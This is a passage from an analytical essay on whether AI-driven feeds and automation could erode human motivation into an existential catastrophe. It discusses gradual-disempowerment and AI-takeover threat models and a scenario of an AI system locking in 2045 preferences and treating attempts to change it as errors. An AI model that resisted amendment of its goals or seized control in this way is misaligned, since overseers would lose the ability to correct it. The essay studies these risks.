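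But "without the app" can mean several things. Suppose the illustrator used to draw for ten hours a week in her free time and now doesn't draw at all. These invented figures show how much she might be drawing in other circumstances:

| Imagined world | Hours of drawing a week |
|---|---|
| Her app doesn't exist, but rival apps do | 1 |
| No company offers personalised feeds or films | 5 |
| No such feeds or films, and AI has not taken her job | 8 |

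She has lost one, five or eight hours to the app, depending on the row. The company that makes it could truthfully say it made hardly any difference, because she would otherwise have used a rival's app. Every rival could say the same, yet together the companies account for five hours. None of the three worlds is neutral. Carroll and colleagues' random feed isn't neutral either, since it also changes people and isn't part of anyone's natural life.

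A comparison can show only how much the app has changed her. Calling the change a loss requires judging that drawing is better than watching. If she would otherwise have spent her evenings getting drunk, most people would say the app had done her good, but that is also a judgement about which life is better.

### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who sees a disaster in a population of contented film-watchers may be mistaking a change in preferences for a loss. A devout English farmer of 1700 would make the same mistake about present-day England, where people shop on Sundays, marry outside their faith or not at all, and let their daughters live alone in cities. He would think they had lost nearly everything that makes life worth living, and he would think it worse still if they told him they were happy. Later in the eighteenth century, critics warned that novels would make young women idle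 and unfit for ordinary life. Most people in England are now glad of these changes, and glad that the farmer could not prevent them.

Outside pressures also shaped the preferences that critics of feeds want to protect. People learned to respect hard work from employers and schools, and because they feared hunger. Those who write about the decline of effort have usually benefited from their own effort, which makes them poor judges of a life without it. And if contented adults can be wrong about what is good for them, someone else has to decide which preferences count. Churches and governments have claimed that power and have often abused it.

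Nussbaum acknowledges that feminists face the same charge when they criticise what women in poor villages have learned to accept. Many people are reluctant to overrule even a preference for something terrible. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people tended to see her attitude as rational, free and part of who she is. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the test should be how the person herself appraises them. Elster quotes La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, which ends by asking whether it wasn't better for the fox to scorn the grapes than to complain.

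This is a strong reply, and it shows that an earlier generation's disapproval is weak evidence of a loss. But we judge the farmer's fears by values that the changes helped to give us, so our approval is also weak evidence that nothing was lost. People whose lives had become worse might approve of the changes just as much.

Contentment is not a reliable guide either. The women in Andhra Pradesh became less content as their lives improved, yet they told Nussbaum they would not go back. Presumably people can also become more content as their lives get worse. Many of the changes the farmer would have hated also gave people more choices, such as when women became able to earn their own living. The illustrator has gained a new kind of film, but if she loses the ability to draw, she will have fewer choices than before.

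Leaving people alone is also not neutral when companies are already shaping what they want. Banks argued that a state or an AI that claims only to satisfy people's preferences is no longer neutral if it also forms them. Banks proposed protecting each person's ability to make decisions and making fewer decisions for them, much as parents hope their children will become their equals. An opponent of paternalism could accept much of this, because a law that made companies tell users how a feed was changing them, or a council that paid for evening drawing classes, would not force anyone to draw.

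If the illustrator knows how the app works, is glad to want what she wants and could go back to drawing next week, the anti-paternalist is probably right about her. But that may not hold if billions of people made her choice. If nobody were left to teach drawing, the next generation could not choose it. If scientists lost interest in their work in the same way, diseases would go uncured, and the patients would not have agreed to that.

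AI might do the science instead, and do it better. The remaining question would then be whether it matters that people achieve anything themselves. Everyone's contented idleness would be an existential catastrophe only if human achievement mattered a great deal, even if nobody wanted it any more, and if the idleness were permanent. Banks thought that humanity's potential includes what people themselves can become, but was not sure that losing that part would count as an existential risk.

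## How a change in preferences could become a permanent catastrophe

In 2013 Nick Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four kinds. The first is extinction. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never develop most of the technology they could have. In flawed realisation, they develop it but get little of value from it. In subsequent ruination, they start well and then wreck their prospects. A world of contented, idle people would be stagnation if research stopped when they lost interest in it, or flawed realisation if AI carried on the research and people used the results for better entertainment.

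In *The precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Only some want an enforced dystopia, such as the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and nobody wants an undesired one. As an example of an undesired dystopia, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society where everybody gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and helps to kill anyone who stops. They all hate the arrangement, but nobody can safely be the first to quit.

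Most people in a desired dystopia like it. Bostrom's example is a society that hands more and more of its activity to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, until the economy is thriving but no conscious beings remain to benefit from it.

The argument about feeds and automation leads most naturally to a desired dystopia, which nobody in it is trying to leave. A milder version would be an undesired dystopia, like the campus where many students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok but none will leave on their own. People have a better chance of escaping an undesired dystopia because they already want to and only need a way to act together. A shift in preferences can remove that wish to escape, so it matters to the sixth step whether or not the new preferences are worse.

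Some futures are hard to classify. Suppose ten billion people live healthy, comfortable and amusing lives for a million years and never invent anything. That future hardly fits Ord's phrase "little or no value", but humanity might still have lost most of what it could have achieved. A classical utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, might call it a catastrophe even if everyone lived forever as well as the luckiest people do today, as long as far better lives were possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might see little wrong with either future.

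A worldwide slump that lasted two centuries would be a terrible waste, but it would be short compared with the roughly 300,000 years humans have existed. A slump would be an existential catastrophe only if something stopped every later generation from recovering, or destroyed humanity while the slump lasted.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues build their case for gradual disempowerment from six claims:

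1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve human preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them in line. People influence them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
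4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Drift in one system worsens drift in the others. A company can use its wealth to win favourable laws, for instance, and then use the laws to get richer.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

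The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a selfish reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and it knows that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If it instead relied on taxes from a few AI companies and had automated its police, it could withstand a general strike. States that depend on oil revenue are a rough precedent, since many give their citizens little say in government. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the outcome may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives.

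The account of culture is less familiar. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, and a way of life that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none now. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates, an idea could spread widely even if it harms the people who encounter it. It would be like a virus that has adapted to another species and only occasionally infects humans. The virus doesn't depend on humans to spread, so nothing limits the harm it does to them.

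This argument is slightly overstated. As long as companies earn money from human customers or human attention, they have to make things that attract people. This gives people some protection, though Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the crisp-eating guest suggests it is weak.

In a 2026 essay, KunYuan, the founder of an AI company in Singapore, describes how the end state might look in an office. AI defines the problem, selects the evidence, ranks the options and drafts the reasons, and a person clicks to approve. Every stage is recorded as a human decision, though nobody has formed a judgement. KunYuan calls the final result "subjecthood death", meaning that people are still alive but no longer direct their own future. Each step towards it looks like an improvement, because the reports get clearer and the approvals get faster. The essay expresses a concern and contains no measurements,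 but the office it describes resembles that of the hospital administrator who now mostly checks drafts.

People could become disempowered without any change in what they want, but a preference shift would make this more likely. The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues shows why. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to them on LessWrong that disempowerment of this kind seemed implausible if developers had a cheap way to make each AI do what its owner intends. An owner could ask such an assistant whether a proposed law would leave people powerless in twenty years, and could tell it to help stop the law. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead regards disempowerment as the baseline even if AIs do what their owners intend, because people will voluntarily give them more and more power. Mowshowitz also doubts that humans would survive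 for long afterwards.

Greenblatt's objection works only if people want to keep their influence. If someone wants only to watch films, a perfectly loyal AI assistant will just provide them. So if most people stopped caring about public affairs, they would lose what may be their best protection against gradual disempowerment, even if their AI did exactly what they asked.

But some people would still want money and political office, and their loyal assistants would help them get both. These ambitious few would probably end up ruling the many who had stopped caring. That future might be dreadful and could be permanent, but humans would still be in charge.

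Retired people are another difficulty for the second claim. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have a lot of political influence and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions, so votes and property can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. The comparison is imperfect because most workers expect to retire and so have a reason to defend pensions. AI systems would have no similar reason to protect humans.

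Even if all six claims are correct, they don't show that people's loss of influence would be permanent. For some years voters would have less economic power but could still vote to tax the owners of AI or reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that each loss makes the next one harder to resist. Nobody knows how quickly that would happen compared with an electoral cycle.

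### Addiction and falling births

Turchin and a co-author asked what kind of pleasure could endanger civilisation. In their account, a catastrophic "super-drug" must act worldwide, affect a large part of the population and keep its hold on people for a human lifetime. They list eight features that would help it do so. They were thinking mainly of brain stimulation and home-made drugs, but a feed of videos generated for each viewer meets several of the criteria.

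| Feature of a "super-drug" | Does a personalised video feed have it? |
|---|---|
| It consists of knowledge, or of materials that are easy to get | Partly. Anyone with a phone can watch, but the company can switch the feed off |
| It is simple to use | Yes |
| It draws users towards larger doses | Partly. Use forms a habit, but average time on social media has stopped rising in many countries |
| Users spread it to others | Partly. People share clips, and stay because their friends do |
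| Its long-term effects are hard to see | Yes, if it has them |
| It does not look bad at first | Yes for most users, though parents and regulators are increasingly wary |
| It overwhelms society's attempts to control it | Unclear, since most of the attempts are recent |
| An ideology defends it | Hardly. People are more likely to apologise for their screen time than to preach it |

The fifth feature is that the harm arrives at an intermediate speed. If a drug kills quickly, everyone can see the danger and most people avoid it, and if it kills very slowly, societies have time to adapt. The dangerous kind falls between the two and spreads widely before anyone has recognised what it does.

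No addiction in history has reached that level. Turchin argues this is because addictions have either progressed slowly enough for countermeasures or affected only small groups. Drug overdoses killed about 72,000 Americans in 2017, a national disaster but under 3 per cent of all deaths. New pleasures can also replace worse ones. Turchin suggests that alcoholism in Russia has declined partly because people found social networks and games more appealing.

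The laboratory evidence is less frightening than people often think. The famous 1954 experiment did not show rats with electrodes in their brains pressing a lever until they starved, as people often say it did, because the researchers killed the animals to examine them. In a 1976 experiment that gave monkeys unlimited access to stimulant drugs, many overdosed within days. Some of the others survived the full month, and one was eating normally again within two weeks. Opioids most often kill by stopping a person's breathing, which a video feed can't do.

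Turchin and a co-author think reward stimulation alone is very unlikely to cause extinction, for two reasons. First, they find it hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time, and this point seems right. Second, they think variety protects people, because someone who moves between many artificial pleasures is living something like an ordinary life, unlike someone who only presses a button. That protection would be weaker if all the variety came from one app.

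Falling birth rates are the slower danger. Turchin expects reward stimulation to reduce fertility, but gives no data on feeds or games. The arrival of soap operas in Brazil lowered births by about 6 per cent, a small part of a decline that had many other causes. The effects of a lasting fall are still worth working out.

If women everywhere had 1.4 children on average, when about 2.1 would keep the population steady, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the one before. With 30 years to a generation, eight billion people would become one billion in about 150 years and one million in about 670. Fertility would have to stay this low for more than twenty generations to bring humanity that close to extinction.

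The population decline would probably not continue indefinitely, because people differ in how many children they have. Suppose that 1 per cent of the world's eight billion people belong to communities that average three children, and that those children stay and have families of the same size. After 180 years, these communities have grown from 80 million people to about 680 million, while the rest of the population has shrunk to about 700 million. The total reaches a low of about 1.4 billion and then rises. But if more than 30 per cent of each generation leave for the wider society and its feeds, these communities shrink too, and the recovery does not happen.

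### Values fixed at a bad moment

Lock-in could make a temporary change in preferences permanent. Suppose that in 2045 a government puts an AI system in charge of schools, broadcasting and town planning, with instructions to give citizens what they want. It trains the system on what they want that year, which is mostly passive entertainment. Twenty years later, many citizens are bored and want something else, but the system still follows their 2045 preferences and treats attempts to change it as errors.

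Updating the system with a new survey every year would not necessarily help. If nobody attends the drawing classes, the system closes them. Children who have never seen anyone draw do not ask for lessons, so each year's survey gives the same result as the last. People's values could change in principle, but the system keeps removing the experiences that might change them.

Human institutions have trouble keeping their values fixed even when they try, because founders die and their successors misunderstand those values or find them embarrassing. Software doesn't age, and engineers can copy it exactly and check each copy against the original. An AI system could therefore enforce the wishes of a dead ruler, or the tastes of a dead generation, much more faithfully than any priesthood or civil service has.

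The longer a slump in motivation lasts, the greater the risk that it becomes permanent. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody makes society's values permanent, the risk is about 5 per cent for a slump lasting 5 years and 26 per cent for one lasting 30 years. The habits in the social media experiments mostly faded within weeks, which suggests that slumps would be short, but those participants returned to a society that had not changed.

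Several things must go wrong together for a change in preferences to become a permanent catastrophe. Somebody has to give an AI system authority over the people who might want to change it, with no way to amend its goals. This has to happen worldwide, or other countries must be unable to offer an alternative. A population with little ambition also has to produce leaders ambitious enough to attempt such a project. Those leaders might instead lock in the values of an energetic minority, or of whoever built the system, in which case the public's preferences would hardly matter.

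### A public less able to handle other dangers

A loss of motivation could also contribute to a catastrophe that something else triggers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts a sudden "decisive" disaster with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock sets off a chain of failures. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* similarly distinguishes risk factors from the event that directly causes the catastrophe. One of its risk factors is damage to how people find information and make decisions, since a society that can't agree on whom to believe will find it harder to act together.

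Even a temporary change in preferences could lead to a permanent catastrophe by raising the risk of one while it lasts. Suppose that war, engineered diseases and uncontrolled AI together carry an existential risk of 0.2 per cent a year, and that a distracted, poorly informed public raises this to 0.3 per cent. Over fifty years, the total risk would rise from about 10 to 14 per cent. An existential disaster in year 40 would be permanent even if people would otherwise have recovered their drive by year 60.

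It is much less clear how far the public's state of mind affects such risks, and there is some evidence against an effect. In Javanese villages, better television reception reduced attendance at meetings about a new road, but no more of the road money went missing. A few specialists do most of the work of detecting a new virus or testing an AI system, and they may be the last to lose interest. Voters matter more when a government has to find the money or impose something unpopular, such as a lockdown or a pause in AI development.

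Algorithms also do not always encourage people to linger. In *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 2/6*, Pasha Kamyshev writes that search engines are designed to get users to click a link quickly and not come back, while social media sites are designed to keep them there. Kamyshev adds that search use is correlated with better brain function, and heavy passive use of social media with worse mental health. These correlations do not establish cause, but the two goals do differ, which suggests that software could help the public understand a danger as easily as it distracts them from one.

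### The 31 and 92 per cent estimates

Kamyshev is unusual in putting numbers on the danger. The first part of the series, written in 2022, gives a 31 per cent chance that Western civilisation will collapse by 2033 if companies do not align today's narrow AI systems with people's interests. The estimate rises to 92 per cent by 2070, even if nobody builds general AI that matches humans. If somebody does build it, Kamyshev separately puts the risk that it causes an existential catastrophe at more than 35 per cent.

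The first two figures imply a chance of collapse of about 3.3 per cent a year until 2033 and 5.7 per cent a year after that. Four years have passed without a collapse, but at 3.3 per cent a year the chance of that was 87 per cent, so it is only weak evidence about whether Kamyshev is right.

Kamyshev bases the figures mainly on history. One source is the fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought that empires rise through social cohesion and fall as they lose it. Another is a popular version of his theory in which empires last about 250 years, an age the United States reached in 2026. Kamyshev considers the loss of cohesion more important than the exact number, and cites people having fewer friends, rising debt and a drop in American life expectancy from 78.8 years in 2014 to 76.1 in 2021.

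There are good reasons to distrust the result. Kamyshev does not show how these observations lead to 31 per cent rather than 3 or 60. A proper base rate would count the states that survived as well as those that fell, and the Ottoman Empire, for example, lasted about 600 years. The pandemic caused much of the fall in life expectancy, which was back up to 78.4 years by 2023.

The definition of collapse is also very broad, covering hyperinflation, civil war, or average life expectancy below 65. Kamyshev expects hyperinflation to be the most likely form and gives a more than 95 per cent chance that a collapse would involve high inflation, which is partly true by definition. One historical example is the British pound, which lost 90 per cent of its value between 1950 and 1982. That is about 7.5 per cent inflation a year, and Britain was much richer by the end. Germany, Hungary and Poland all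 had far worse inflation and recovered.

Kamyshev's series treats a collapse of this kind as a separate danger from existential ones, but one that would leave people less competent to deal with them. The series is about social cohesion, so even a reader who accepted the 92 per cent figure could not use it as an estimate for the argument about motivation.

### Multiplying the six steps

Someone who wants an estimate has to build it from the steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, does this for a different danger, AI systems that seek power over people. Carlsmith assigned six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming the earlier premises were true. They multiply to about 5 per cent by 2070, which *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* calls highly unstable. Adding ten points to each of the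 first five probabilities would raise the result to 12 per cent. Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent about a year later.

Multiplying probabilities along a long chain like this can give too low an estimate. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave each stage a 50 per cent chance and arrived at about 2 per cent overall, but Trump won the nomination. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People who judge each step separately tend to forget that if the early steps happen, they have probably misjudged something that also makes the later steps more likely.

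The same thing could happen with the argument about motivation. The figures below are invented. The second column gives the chance of each step on its own. The other two columns suppose that nobody knows how malleable human wants are, but that there is a 20 per cent chance that people are "pliable", so that technology changes them easily and deeply, and an 80 per cent chance that they are "sturdy". For each step, the average of the two cases, weighted by those chances, equals the probability in the second column.

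| Step | Considered alone | If people are pliable | If people are sturdy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds change preferences | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Automation removes reasons for effort | 60% | 80% | 55% |
| Each strengthens the other | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| The effect reaches most of the world | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Nothing corrects it | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| The outcome is bad and permanent | 10% | 30% | 5% |
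| All six | 0.18% | 10.9% | 0.03% |

Multiplying the second column gives 0.18 per cent, or about one chance in 550. Allowing for the two cases gives

0.2 × 10.9 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 2.2 per cent

which is twelve times as high, though no single step has become more likely. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that people are pliable. However strongly the steps are linked, the total can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, which here is 10 per cent.

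Links between steps can also lower the total probability. If a change reaches most of the world quickly, it is easier to notice, and governments are more likely to respond. If the fourth step halves the chance of the fifth in this way, it halves the total probability. A loss of drive that stayed mild and patchy would attract less opposition, but it would also be less catastrophic.

A bad outcome could also occur without all six steps. Feeds and automation might each do enough damage alone, in which case the third step can be dropped, doubling the simple product to 0.36 per cent. The indirect route does not require a permanent change in preferences, so a full estimate would have to add it separately. The inputs are probably too uncertain to justify a single figure with two decimal places, but the exercise shows which assumptions an estimate depends on. Most of the disagreement is likely to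 be about how pliable people are and about the sixth step.

### Time to react, and people who keep their drive

The most common objection is that a slow catastrophe gives people time to prevent it. A pandemic can spread worldwide in weeks, whereas a decline in ambition would take decades and show up in schools, recruitment offices and tax receipts. The forces that could reverse such a decline are also slow, but most have responded faster to social media feeds than they did to tobacco.

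Having time to respond helps only if people use it. Turchin worries that new pleasures may arrive faster than societies can develop customs for handling them. France developed such customs for wine over many centuries, but some northern peoples had no chance to do so for vodka. If the change affects what people want, those who would have to react are the ones it has changed, so they may not be very interested in responding even with thirty years' warning.

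Turchin expects natural selection eventually to favour people who resist the change, but they would gain other advantages within a generation. If most people in a country lost interest in careers, anyone who still wanted to run a company or a ministry would face less competition. Children whose parents limit their screen time may get the best places at university.

Science and exploration have also never needed everyone. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, roughly one person in 900. If nine-tenths of the world's people became idle, the remaining tenth could still supply that number many times over, unless nearly everyone with a talent for research was among the idle. On this view, a general loss of drive would make the world more unequal and make humanity's potential depend on fewer people, but it would not destroy that potential.

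This objection is strong against the extinction and stagnation scenarios but weaker against lock-in, because a determined minority can't outcompete a system that already controls what everyone may do. It also doesn't show that the minority would use its position kindly.

### Whether slow drift comes too late to matter

Some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project in November 2026, think AI could surpass human experts by about 2028. If they are right, events in the next few years may determine humanity's future, long before interest in work could fade over generations.

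The change in preferences looks very slow by comparison. Suppose the reported fall in young Americans' conscientiousness is real, feeds caused all of it, and it continues at about 0.05 standard deviations a year. The first two assumptions are generous. A fall of 1.7 standard deviations, enough to put the average person below about 95 per cent of the original population, would then take 34 years. By the start of 2028, young people's conscientiousness would have fallen by only about another 0.05 standard deviations.

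Stronger AI could shorten this timeline. A fivefold speedup would cut 34 years to about 7. Better AI would speed up the first two steps together, by making more absorbing videos and companions and by taking over remote work more quickly. But children would still take eighteen years to grow up, which limits the speedup because the Italian evidence suggests that entertainment has its most lasting effects on them. AI could also speed up the remedies, for example by patiently tutoring people who want to start again.

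The timing objection also assumes that little of importance will be left to decide once AI has overtaken human experts. That would be true if the AI seized control or killed everyone. But if people keep control, they will live for decades alongside machines that do almost everything better than they can. Mowshowitz expects people to start giving their power away under those conditions, and they would also have the least reason to learn anything difficult. If such AI arrives early, a slow loss of motivation would be less urgent than the danger of losing control in 2028, but that loss could also begin in earnest sooner.
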